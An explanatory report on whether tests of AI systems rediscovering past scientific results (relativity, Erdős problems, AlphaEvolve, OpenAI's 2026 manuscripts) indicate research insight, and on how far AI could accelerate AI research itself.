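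A test by Sun and Saparov, which Balani and Panda describe, could give Zahavy better support. Models had to find the simplest correct explanation for facts about made-up worlds. They did reasonably well in simple worlds and much worse in complex ones, even after extra training. This suggests that current models are weak at abduction, but it doesn't show that abduction is impossible for them, as we would need to generalise from a 3-billion-parameter model to every larger one.

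### How far relativity was from existing work

The equations of special relativity were in print before Einstein's paper. Lorentz had published formulas for converting measurements between someone at rest and someone moving at a constant speed v. The one for time is

t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²)

where x is position, t is time and c is the speed of light. For a clock that moves at 60% of the speed of light, x = 0.6ct, and the formula gives t′ = 0.8t. When 10 seconds have passed for someone at rest, t′ is 8 seconds. According to Zahavy, predecessors such as the mathematician Henri Poincaré called t′ "fictitious time", a convenience for calculation. Einstein said that it was simply time, and that the moving clock really would show 8 seconds.

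The May 2026 protocol counts a solution as a success if it is "formally equivalent" to the historical one. A system that restated Lorentz's theory, including the ether, would have the right formulas and might pass, although it had only copied what was already in the literature by 1904. To detect Einstein's contribution, a judge would have to ask how the system interprets t′.

Einstein's later accounts may have made the leap to special relativity look larger than it was. His 1905 paper cites no earlier work. *Gibbs and Einstein in 1902* (2026), a study of his early physics, describes how he kept presenting the theory as following almost naturally from tensions within electromagnetism, and left out Lorentz's contribution even in a 1940 address. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) also says that the equations of electromagnetism already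 contained "the seed of special relativity".

Still, Lorentz and Poincaré had those equations and didn't take the step. Special relativity was reachable in 1904, and much of it was already written down, but it evidently wasn't obvious to two of the people best placed to see it.

General relativity took Einstein several steps, so the size of the leap depends on the cut-off:

| Cut-off | What was in print | What remained |
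|---|---|---|
| End of 1904 | Lorentz's formulas and the failure to detect the ether | A new understanding of time, then everything below |
| End of 1906 | Special relativity | The equivalence principle, then everything below |
| End of 1911 | The equivalence principle | Gravity as the curvature of space and time, and its equations |
| End of 1913 | A draft theory using curvature, with the wrong equations | The right equations |

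The third row raises a problem for Hassabis's test. Einstein had the thought about falling and gravity in 1907, while finishing a review article. He published it in that article and returned to it in a 1911 paper on how gravity bends light. So a system with all the knowledge of 1911 would already have the idea that Zahavy considers the real leap. Testing whether a system could make that leap would require a cut-off about five years earlier.

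The work remaining after 1911 was still hard. Einstein needed the help of his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, who found the right way to describe curvature and came very close to the final equations in 1913. The two rejected these equations because they wrongly believed they didn't reduce to Newton's for weak gravity, and Einstein spent two more years on a theory that didn't work. Zahavy compares this stage to a search that current AI systems could plausibly carry out, including finding the mistake.

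By the last weeks of 1915 Einstein was racing the mathematician David Hilbert, who had taken up the problem that year after hearing Einstein lecture on it. This partly resembles a multiple discovery, but Hilbert worked independently only on the last steps. He got the question and the physical principles from Einstein, much as a system being tested gets them from the tester.

### One case and a very high bar

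Even a fair test on relativity would give only one result, which is a poor measure of a general ability. A system that could make one in ten of the great leaps of the past would fail a single test 90% of the time, and ten tests in a row 35% of the time. The May 2026 protocol leaves open how many breakthroughs a system should have to rediscover. Each new one may need a new cut-off, and so a new model trained from scratch. Wolf's idea of using a recent discovery would avoid the retraining, but there are few recent leaps to choose from.

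Testers could learn more from each historical case by breaking it into parts. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* leaves aside whether the 1911 test is a good one, divides the path from observations to theory into four moves, and tests each separately. The cut-offs in the table above would serve a similar purpose. If a system could finish the theory from 1913 but not from 1906, testers would know fairly precisely what it lacks.

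Committees choose cases in which the leap succeeded. Einstein's rivals and predecessors also made bold proposals, and most of those proposals are now forgotten. A system that proposed 1,000 strange theories of gravity, one of them correct, would have matched Einstein's result without his judgment. The May 2026 protocol guards against this by ending the run when the system insists on a wrong answer. But this rule is too strict, because Einstein, after whom the test is named, would have failed it. He published the wrong equations in 1913 and defended them for most of the next two years.

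Critics of the Einstein test also object that almost no human could pass it. Thousands of physicists in 1911 had access to the same journals, and general relativity came from one of them, with help. Hassabis can answer that AGI, as he defines it, must cover everything human minds have done, so it's fair to test it against the best of that work. This justifies the test for AGI but not for research insight, which many scientists have without being Einstein. If only one insightful physicist in 1,000 would pass, a system's failure is almost no evidence about whether it has ordinary insight.

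Testers could make the test easier by choosing leaps that more than one person made independently, such as natural selection, which Darwin and Wallace both found. A system that could reach it from a library of the 1840s would still have done more than nearly all the qualified naturalists of the time.

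## Whether rediscovery carries over to new findings

Anyone who takes a rediscovery score as a sign of research ability assumes that a system good at rediscovering last year's findings will also be good at making new ones. This is easiest to check in mathematics, because a computer can confirm a proof on the day a system writes it. Testers can therefore set unanswered questions without waiting for later papers.

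### Matching a record and beating it

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, both matched known results and found better ones on the same set of problems. Its language models write programs that build mathematical objects, an automatic checker scores the objects, and the models revise the best programs over many rounds. One task was to multiply two 4×4 matrices (grids of numbers) with as few multiplications as possible. The schoolbook method takes 64, and a method from 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve found a method for complex numbers that takes 48. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve tried 54 matrix sizes, matched the best known result in 38 and improved on it in 14.

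The same lectures report that on more than 50 open problems from several branches of mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75% and beat it in about 20%. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports matches on most of 67 problems and improvements on several.

Some records can't be beaten, so AlphaEvolve's results don't show that about one match in five turns into a discovery. If there were 50 problems and 30 of the records were already the best possible, its ten improvements came from the other 20 problems, a success rate of one in two. If only five records were already the best possible, the rate was 10 in 45. Some matches may also be constructions that the language models had read about, which can't be true of an improvement.

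AlphaEvolve has another advantage over systems that propose research ideas. Its checker scores each attempt, so it can measure improvement both up to the best known result and beyond it. Research proposals have no comparable score that connects resembling a published paper to producing a new finding. Success at rediscovery is therefore probably more closely related to success at new discovery in AlphaEvolve's problems than in most research.

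### Open problems chosen in advance

An answer that seems new can also turn out to be already published. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, corrected the claim. "Open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed.

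Bloom has since helped build a test that guards against this. For *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), he picked 68 conjectures from 652 open problems. He chose ones that seemed especially hard and interesting, and for which a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It gets one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, no internet access and a library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 and earlier.

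GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture in that run, but at a cost of $405, so it didn't count. Adamczewski and Bloom then let Astra make more attempts, some with larger budgets, and its total rose to five:

| Erdős problem | What it asks | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
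|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How small the numbers can be in a set whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Whether a network that is almost two-colourable can need infinitely many colours | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47–$271 |
| 126 | How many primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154–$249 |
| 548 | How many links force a network to contain every tree of a given size | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
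| 571 | How fast the number of links can grow in a network that avoids some pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Another 172 completed attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures all failed, and the whole effort cost more than $220,000. Bloom had judged all 68 conjectures to be hard. Astra solved one of them on every attempt, with one attempt costing $47, but never solved most of them.

Problem 1 is probably the oldest open problem Erdős posed, from 1931, when he was 18. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have 16 subsets, all with different sums, and the largest number is half of 2⁴. The subsets of 3, 5, 6 and 7 also have different sums, but the largest number is only 7/16 of 2⁴. Erdős asked whether, for sets of n numbers with this property, the largest must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best sets known had brought the fraction down to about 0.22. Astra proved that large enough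 sets can make the fraction as small as one likes, so the answer is no.

Erdős and two colleagues had also expected the opposite answer to problem 74. Someone extrapolating from their opinions would therefore have started by expecting the wrong answer, so the result is better evidence against mere extrapolation than a correct forecast of next year's papers.

Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may be solved by "a small tweak of existing methods that was previously missed", and they say that many Erdős problems AI had solved earlier were obscure and needed only slight changes to well-known techniques. Most of the 68 conjectures, however, had received a great deal of attention for decades. If a tweak was enough to solve one, many specialists had overlooked it, so the solution meets the definition of insight as a result that competent peers would not have expected.

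Finding out how close a solution was to existing work can take some research. After OpenAI announced a result on a problem called soficity, the mathematician Fournier-Facio told Scientific American that two recent human-written papers showed that the field had not been stuck. OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to credit them, but the press release didn't mention either paper.

### The October manuscripts

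On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems. Nearly every result came from one agent answering one prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, and the average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

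The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is central to understanding which problems computers can solve even approximately, and a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open question about prime numbers. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the Riemann result was an exception to the usual procedure and that a person edited its write-up.

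Independent checking has only begun. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had ruined the argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. By late November about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

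If each family answers one of the 4,000 problems, the model solved about 9% of them. If only the 42% of families with Lean proofs are correct, it solved about 4%. Both estimates are rough because a family can cover several problems and OpenAI published only the results it considered significant.

Bloom's list is a useful check because OpenAI didn't choose it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tracks the list, reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release. The unreleased model had therefore solved at most a quarter. That is still a big change from August, when no proof of any of them was known.

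A Lean proof shows that a result is true, but a mathematician still has to judge whether it matters. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and found seven relevant and only one verified in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Other specialists couldn't follow the arguments. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes one who read the paper on one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it.

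It is also unclear how the model got its results, because OpenAI has published neither the prompts nor the computing time for individual problems. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland says people should treat claims about a single agent and a single prompt as unverified until others can repeat the work. If an expert steered the model towards a Lean proof, the proof would be just as valid, but it would be weaker evidence of the model's own ability.

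### Solving a problem and posing one

Both AlphaEvolve and Astra worked on problems that other people had posed. Adamczewski and Bloom say that their test measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that "discovering the statements of crucial lemmas" (intermediate results on the way to a proof) "is often much more difficult than proving them".

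Litt's remark also shows that the two abilities overlap, because a solver has to decide what to prove along the way. Problem 74 concerns networks in which linked points must have different colours. The conjecture was that such a network could need infinitely many colours even if two colours were enough for every finite piece after removing a few links. Astra's disproof removes links in stages until two colours are enough for the whole network, then puts them back one stage at a time and shows that three colours still suffice. The last step works because the proof also controls where the third colour appears. The problem doesn't mention this condition, so Astra had to come up with it.

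People can choose a good question and leave much of the proof to a model. In October the particle physicist Nathaniel Craig, who is spending a year at OpenAI, published a result on how to simulate certain particles on a grid of points. He proposed a strategy for extending an approach that Martin Lüscher had taken in 1998, and the model Astra then led the proof, after several rounds of discussion with Craig and outside experts. In *AI and Chiral Fermions*, the mathematician Peter Woit writes that he can see only three papers in 25 years in which anyone else tried to extend Lüscher's approach, although Craig cites nearly 60 proposals for the wider problem. Craig's contribution was to notice that others had mostly left a promising approach alone, and a rediscovery test that supplies the question would not have measured that.

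OpenAI's manuscripts may include questions that the model posed itself. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. Infobae reports that OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the release contains evidence about posing questions as well as solving them, but that evidence would be hard to interpret. A model that invents thousands of questions can answer the easy ones, and its successes will look impressive if nobody sees the rest. This is why Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

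Claude's enzyme search is a better example of finding a question because nobody had told the system to look for repeats. However, the dispute over earlier unpublished work is unresolved.

### A contested theory of gravity

A proof can't settle whether a new theory in physics is right. On 25 November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (2026), a preprint that other experts have not yet reviewed. He wrote it over several months with GPT-6 Astra, which processed about 400 million tokens. He gives Stanford University as his affiliation but also works at OpenAI, which supplied the computing, according to Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026).

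When physicists apply quantum rules to Einstein's theory of gravity in the usual way, they get infinities they can't remove. Chandrasekaran begins with light cones, the surfaces that light traces as it spreads from a point. He solves the equations that restrict gravity on these surfaces without using quantum theory, then turns the remaining variables into quantum ones. His main claim is that this gives a finite answer for the creation and destruction of a pair of gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity.

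Most of the preprint's other checks are rediscoveries. The theory yields the known formula for black hole entropy and, at low energies, Einstein's equations. RBC-Ukraine's *400 млн токенів GPT-6* adds that the theory's correction to the entropy formula agrees with one the physicist Ashoke Sen had derived by another method.

A theory of quantum gravity has to pass such checks, because one that contradicted Einstein's equations at low energies would be wrong. Passing them is much weaker evidence that it is right. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), which appeared five days before the preprint, draws the same distinction with general relativity. Einstein's theory explained the known shift in Mercury's orbit without any adjustment, but physicists still wanted a new prediction. The theory also predicted that the Sun would bend starlight, which astronomers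 observed in 1919. Chandrasekaran and Astra could have known the black hole formulas in advance, so how much the matches count depends on whether anything in their theory was chosen to produce them. Their theory describes only empty space and doesn't yet make a measurable prediction that would distinguish it from its rivals.

Critics have attacked the theory itself. *ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации* (2026), a Russian news report, summarises one detailed objection. In Einstein's theory, the laws of physics don't depend on the choice of coordinates. The preprint assumes that the quantum version of Einstein's theory keeps this property, but it doesn't prove that any consistent theory meets all its assumptions, so its finite answer for gravitons could come from a theory that doesn't exist.

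Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony* reports other reactions. Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist, says the work solves none of the serious problems. Woit, who had been much more interested in Craig's result, calls the work an OpenAI publicity stunt. Hontas Farmer, an astrophysicist, says it contains nothing testable and overlaps with many published ideas. Nirmalya Kajuri, also a physicist, is more favourable and points out that work on this scale would once have taken years.

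If Farmer is right about the overlap, the preprint may be closer to extrapolation than to a new idea. Even if the theory holds up, it will be weak evidence that Astra can choose research directions, because Chandrasekaran was already working in the area. The preprint cites a related paper he wrote with Flanagan in January 2026. Describing his work on another paper in October, he said that the scientist chooses the question, sets the physical assumptions and judges which answers matter.

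### Ideas after someone has tried them

Most fields have nothing like Lean, so testers can find out whether an idea is good only by carrying it out. In 2025 Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang tested ideas about language technology this way. They gave each of 43 expert researchers a randomly chosen idea, written by either another expert or a language model. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a four-page paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea had come from.

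Reviewers had also scored the ideas before anyone tried them. After the work was done, scores fell significantly more for the AI's ideas than for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty, enough that the human ideas came out ahead in some comparisons. The result is little evidence of how good today's models are, because the AI's ideas came from a 2024 model and 43 projects are too few for fine comparisons. It is still a reason for caution about rediscovery tests, which also judge proposals before anyone has carried them out. A proposal can count as a hit if it names the right problem and approach but omits the details that decide whether the approach works.

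### Whether the two abilities go together

No published study appears to have tested the same group of systems on both rediscovery and unanswered questions, then checked whether the systems that did well on one also did well on the other. AlphaEvolve has both matched and improved on known results, but results from a single system can't show such a correlation.

Some models have been tested on both answered and open questions, though in different studies. *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026) reports on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics that the testers had already solved. The problems called for known methods and would take a leading expert almost a day each. Astra got 49 right, and Claude Opus 5.5 got 46. For several problems, the testers first marked Astra wrong and later found mistakes in their own solutions. Astra scored 98% on this test but 3%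 on Bloom's conjectures, so a near-perfect score on answered questions is a poor guide to the success rate on open ones.

Adamczewski and Bloom describe First Proof, a project that lies between rediscovery and new research. Its contributors supplied ten problems from their own research that they had solved but never published. Four AI systems tried them, and referees passed at least one answer for seven of the ten. The problems can't have leaked from earlier papers, but, as in a rediscovery test, each was known to have an answer, here one with a short proof.

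The closest thing to a direct comparison suggests that skill at rediscovery doesn't carry over to new findings. Claude Fable 5.1 needed slightly less help than Astra in the guessing game of Wen and colleagues, but Astra solved two of Bloom's conjectures and Fable 5.1 solved none. Astra also solved both conjectures in all its other completed attempts, so its success wasn't luck. However, the difference in help was tiny, the game used machine-learning papers instead of mathematics, and Fable 5.1 had only one try at each conjecture. Four of the five models solved none, so the Erdős results can't rank those four.

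A study of whether rediscovery scores predict new findings would need open problems easy enough for several models to solve some of them. It would also need to measure the models' ordinary ability. More capable models tend to do better on most tests, so rediscovery scores and new findings would probably rise together even if rediscovery had no special connection to discovery. If a score on routine mathematics problems predicted new theorems just as well, there would be no reason to prefer the rediscovery score. The rediscovery score would have to predict which of two equally capable models will make more new findings.

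## What the scores imply for automated research and AI acceleration

A system can speed up research without having research insight, as a faster computer does. So the claim that a high rediscovery score is a sign that AI will soon accelerate its own development is a separate one, and it could be true even if the objection is right. It depends on a chain of four steps: proposing ideas, choosing the ones worth trying, running the experiments, and using the results to make the next round of research faster. A rediscovery score measures only the first step.

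### How much a faster step helps

Suppose an AI team's typical project takes 100 days. The team spends 90 of them on work that a good extrapolator could do, such as finding the next variation on a known method and adapting last month's code to test it. If a system does this work ten times as fast, it takes 9 days. The rest still takes 10 days, so the project takes 19 days and the team works about 5.3 times as fast (100/19).

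In general, if a is the share of research time that goes to steps the system can take over, and the system does them s times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

However large s becomes, the speed-up never exceeds 1/(1 − a).

| Share of the work the system can take over (a) | Speed-up if s = 2 | s = 10 | s = 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
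| 0.9 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1.98 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. In the example above, the work that the system can't do takes up 10% of the project before the system arrives and 53% afterwards. Anthropic says it has run into the law in its own work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the company's bottleneck as Claude writes more code.

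If the team spends 5 of its 100 days thinking up ideas, a system that thinks of them instantly makes the team only 1.05 times as fast. A high rediscovery score would matter much more if the abilities behind it also helped the system write code and run experiments, but testers have to measure those skills separately.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that a faster team does the same work as before. In practice, people do more of a task when it takes less time. A team that can set up an experiment in an hour may run twenty variations where it used to run two, and get better results as well as faster ones. The system may also learn new steps. If it can do half of the remaining 10 days of work in the example, the limit on the speed-up rises from 10 to 20.

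The formula also treats research as a single sequence of steps, but a team with many copies of a system can test ideas in parallel. Suppose each idea has a 5% chance of working and each test takes a week. A team that tests one idea at a time needs 20 weeks on average to succeed. A team that tests 20 a week has a 64% chance of success each week and needs about 1.6 weeks on average, so it is nearly 13 times as fast, though it runs about 31 tests instead of 20. This works only if the ideas fail independently, which they don't if all 20 rest on the same mistaken assumption.

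The extra tests also need computing power, and coming up with ideas faster does not shorten a training run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and final training runs took 10%. If a company's chips are already busy, a system that doubles the number of good proposals mostly adds to the experiments waiting to run.

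### Were ideas ever scarce?

Some people expect extrapolation alone to speed up AI progress greatly because they think that progress comes mostly from many modest steps. Cunningham and colleagues note that better algorithms cut the computing needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Sixty-nine successive improvements of 10% each would produce that gain, and someone who had read the previous year's papers might have proposed most of them. If progress happened roughly like this, the rediscovered findings that critics call obvious next steps are the kind of work that matters.

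The total doesn't show how large the steps were, however, since ten improvements that each nearly doubled efficiency would also give a factor of 700. The steadiness of past progress fits many small steps somewhat better than a few large ones. But the staff and computing power of leading AI companies were also growing by a factor of two to three or more each year, so the modest steps seem to have needed ever more people and experiments.

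The opposite reading is that ideas are plentiful and progress is limited by experiments and research taste. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some evidence for this. In August 2026 the company restricted where its researchers could run Astra. The following week, computing for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers moved to other models fast enough to offset about 85% of the drop. They evidently had plenty of other experiments to run. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because researchers rarely leave chips idle and nobody outside the company knows how good the substitute experiments were.

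Under both readings, AI systems can propose plausible next steps, but the readings differ on whether more proposals would help. That depends on how well someone can choose among them before testing. Suppose one idea in ten works. A team that picks at random runs ten tests for each success, on average. Suppose instead that a judge first compares the ideas in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and the team tests only the winner.

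| How often the judge picks the idea that works over one that doesn't | Tests per success, choosing from 2 ideas | Choosing from 8 ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 10 | 10 |
| 64% | 8.0 | 5.2 |
| 77% | 6.7 | 3.2 |
| 100% | 5.3 | 1.8 |

Extra ideas don't help if the judge is guessing. With a judge who is right 77% of the time, generating eight ideas per test cuts the number of experiments by two-thirds. The table assumes that the judge's mistakes are unrelated from one comparison to the next, so a judge with a consistent blind spot would do worse. Even so, a system for producing ideas can be useful even if ideas are easy to generate, because moderately good taste in choosing among them can avoid many expensive experiments.

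### How well models choose

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether a model could predict which of two ideas would work better without trying either. (This is a different study from Wen, Ma and Liang's guessing game.) They took pairs of competing methods from AI conference papers, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model, removed the results, and had the model predict which method won on more of the paper's benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs from before June 2024 and gave it a tool for finding and summarising earlier papers. It chose correctly on 77% of 1,585 pairs in which at least one idea was newer than the training pairs.

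Without the training, leading models of the time scored about 50%, even with the search tool. The scoring was a little harsh, because Wen and colleagues asked about each pair twice, swapping the order of the ideas, and marked a model wrong if its answer changed. A model whose answer changed on a fifth of the pairs could score 52% while getting 65% of the rest right.

The researchers also asked 25 experts in language technology to judge 45 of the pairs. Five experts voted on each pair, and the majority was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), compared with 29 (64.4%) for the trained model. Someone guessing at random would get 29 or more right about 4% of the time. The experts spent only nine minutes on each judgment, whereas a researcher choosing a real project can think for weeks and run a pilot.

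A further test used unpublished ideas from the study described earlier, in which researchers spent over 100 hours carrying out each idea. The trained model compared each new idea with a standard method and correctly picked the winner in 21 of 33 cases, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time. If most of the new ideas failed, always picking the standard method might also do as well, so the test needs that rule as a baseline.

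The training seems to have taught the model a form of extrapolation. Accuracy reached 77% when the researchers trained it on results alone, but stayed at 48% when they trained it on its own written reasoning. The model probably learned which kinds of method tend to perform better without learning to explain why. This makes extrapolation harder to distinguish from research taste, because part of a good researcher's taste may also be a feel for what has worked before.

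Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, found that a much smaller model could learn the skill. They built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public benchmark leaderboards and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on most of them. It chose correctly on 77.1% of pairs it had not seen, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without special training. The scoring again counted a changed answer as wrong, so a model that guessed at random each time would score about 25%.

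This result is less impressive as a forecast because the training and test ideas came from the same leaderboards and the same years. A model could learn which families of methods did well in 2021 and apply that to other methods from 2021. A harder test used pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction, and from papers published since 2024. The best trained model scored 49.1% on this test, and GPT-5 scored 46.0%.

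One version of the trained model generated justifications for some choices that called an idea "more recent", although the descriptions gave no dates. Newer methods often win on league tables, so this rule is useful for predicting past results, but it can't help a team choose between two ideas it had this week. Mule and colleagues also acknowledge that they haven't yet shown how much their model would help generate and filter ideas.

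Taste covers more than picking the better of two methods for a known benchmark. A researcher also has to decide whether the benchmark matters, whether the better idea is worth the resources it needs, and whether to drop both and ask something else. However, much AI research does aim to improve scores on known benchmarks, so a narrow kind of taste might be very useful there. Anthropic ran its own comparison of models with its researchers on broader research decisions. According to Cunningham and colleagues' summary, Claude models released in 2025 beat the humans 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time in April 2026.

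### What the companies measure

AI companies have more direct evidence of acceleration than any rediscovery test can provide. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In June the total running time of its research staff's AI agents had only just overtaken the staff's own working time. By mid-August the staff were getting 3.1 eight-hour days of work from agents for every day of human work.

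eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, the company would have about four times as much research labour as before. If it were worth a tenth as much, the company would have about 1.3 times as much. People also had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

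OpenAI classifies its researchers' use of agents with a scheme from Epoch AI, which divides AI research into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agents took on more of every kind of work between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a tiny part of what they wrote. People still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Rediscovery tests mostly concern the design phase, so the largest known gains have come in work these tests don't measure. One sign of those gains is that attendance fell at the office hours where OpenAI teams helped colleagues fix failing experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

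Anthropic's figures also come largely from building and running code. *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, in which a system gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the test fifteen months later. This is also a kind of rediscovery, but the system is told which result to reproduce and has to do the work of reaching it. The company's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If writing code were half of research and had become eight times as fast, the speed-up formula would make research overall only 1.8 times as fast. Lines of code also exaggerate the gain if AI-written programs are longer or if people merge code they later have to replace.

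Staff surveys ask about the overall effect, but the answers are hard to trust. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI capabilities, reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. Among other problems, the sample was small, and METR's earlier research had shown that such answers tend to be badly calibrated. But the review also criticised Anthropic's argument for overlooking that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. Doubts about the survey therefore don't justify confidence that progress isn't accelerating.

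*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET (a policy research centre at Georgetown University), concludes that existing evidence, including benchmarks, is too weak to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. Nearly all the direct evidence comes from what companies choose to publish.

The largest gains under discussion require AI to take over almost all the work. The Decoder describes an Anthropic scenario in which people still set the direction and companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. By the speed-up formula, a hundredfold gain requires AI that can take over at least 99% of the work, and a thousandfold gain requires at least 99.9%. If people keep even 1% of the work, which choosing directions and checking results might well require, the gain can't reach a thousandfold unless that work also changes.

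### Whether the gains compound

A one-off speed-up is different from a process that keeps accelerating. For that, better AI has to make research productive enough to yield still better AI, without ever more people and chips. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of mostly academic economists whose lead author works at METR, worked out how strong this feedback would need to be. Their estimate is easier to follow as one trip around the loop:

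1. In recent years, research effort has roughly tripled each year, counting both people and computing, and so has algorithmic efficiency, which is how little computing a model needs to reach a given level. To keep tripling efficiency, a company therefore has to keep tripling its effort.
2. Tripling efficiency raises a new model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, by about 7 points.
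3. If each point makes research about 15% more productive, 7 points triple the effective effort, or very nearly, and the loop sustains itself. Any stronger effect makes progress accelerate.

The team then compared the threshold with productivity gains so far. The index rose by 16 points between the releases of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported being four times as productive with Claude, which the team thinks is very likely an overestimate. Even a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, well below the 15% threshold. Staff would have needed to become roughly ten times as productive to reach it.

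The feedback may still matter even though it falls short of the threshold. At 9% a point, 7 points make research about 1.9 times as productive, so people and chips would have to add only another factor of 1.6 a year to keep efficiency tripling. If their contribution kept tripling instead, efficiency would eventually grow about twelvefold a year. The real effect is probably smaller, since the 9% comes from a doubtful survey. But the calculation lends some support to METR's criticism, because progress could become several times as fast without sustaining itself.

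The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful, so the current figure may be higher. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. They conclude that the feedback doesn't yet appear strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, but they don't rule one out in the near future.

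Bottlenecks could also weaken the feedback. Suppose running a model requires two kinds of computation, each taking half of the total, and AI researchers make one of them ten times as efficient. By the same speed-up formula, the overall gain is 1/(0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 1.8, and further progress on that part alone can never raise it above 2. The team expects "growth spurts" of this kind, in which AI quickly improves whatever is easiest to check, such as the efficiency of running a model, and then stalls on parts that are expensive to test, such as a new model design.

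*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) accounts for the time a better AI model takes to make research more productive. If developers need six months to train a model, release it to their own staff and learn to use it well, the gains can feed into further research only twice a year, however strong the feedback. The paper also allows for improvements becoming harder to find as AI advances.

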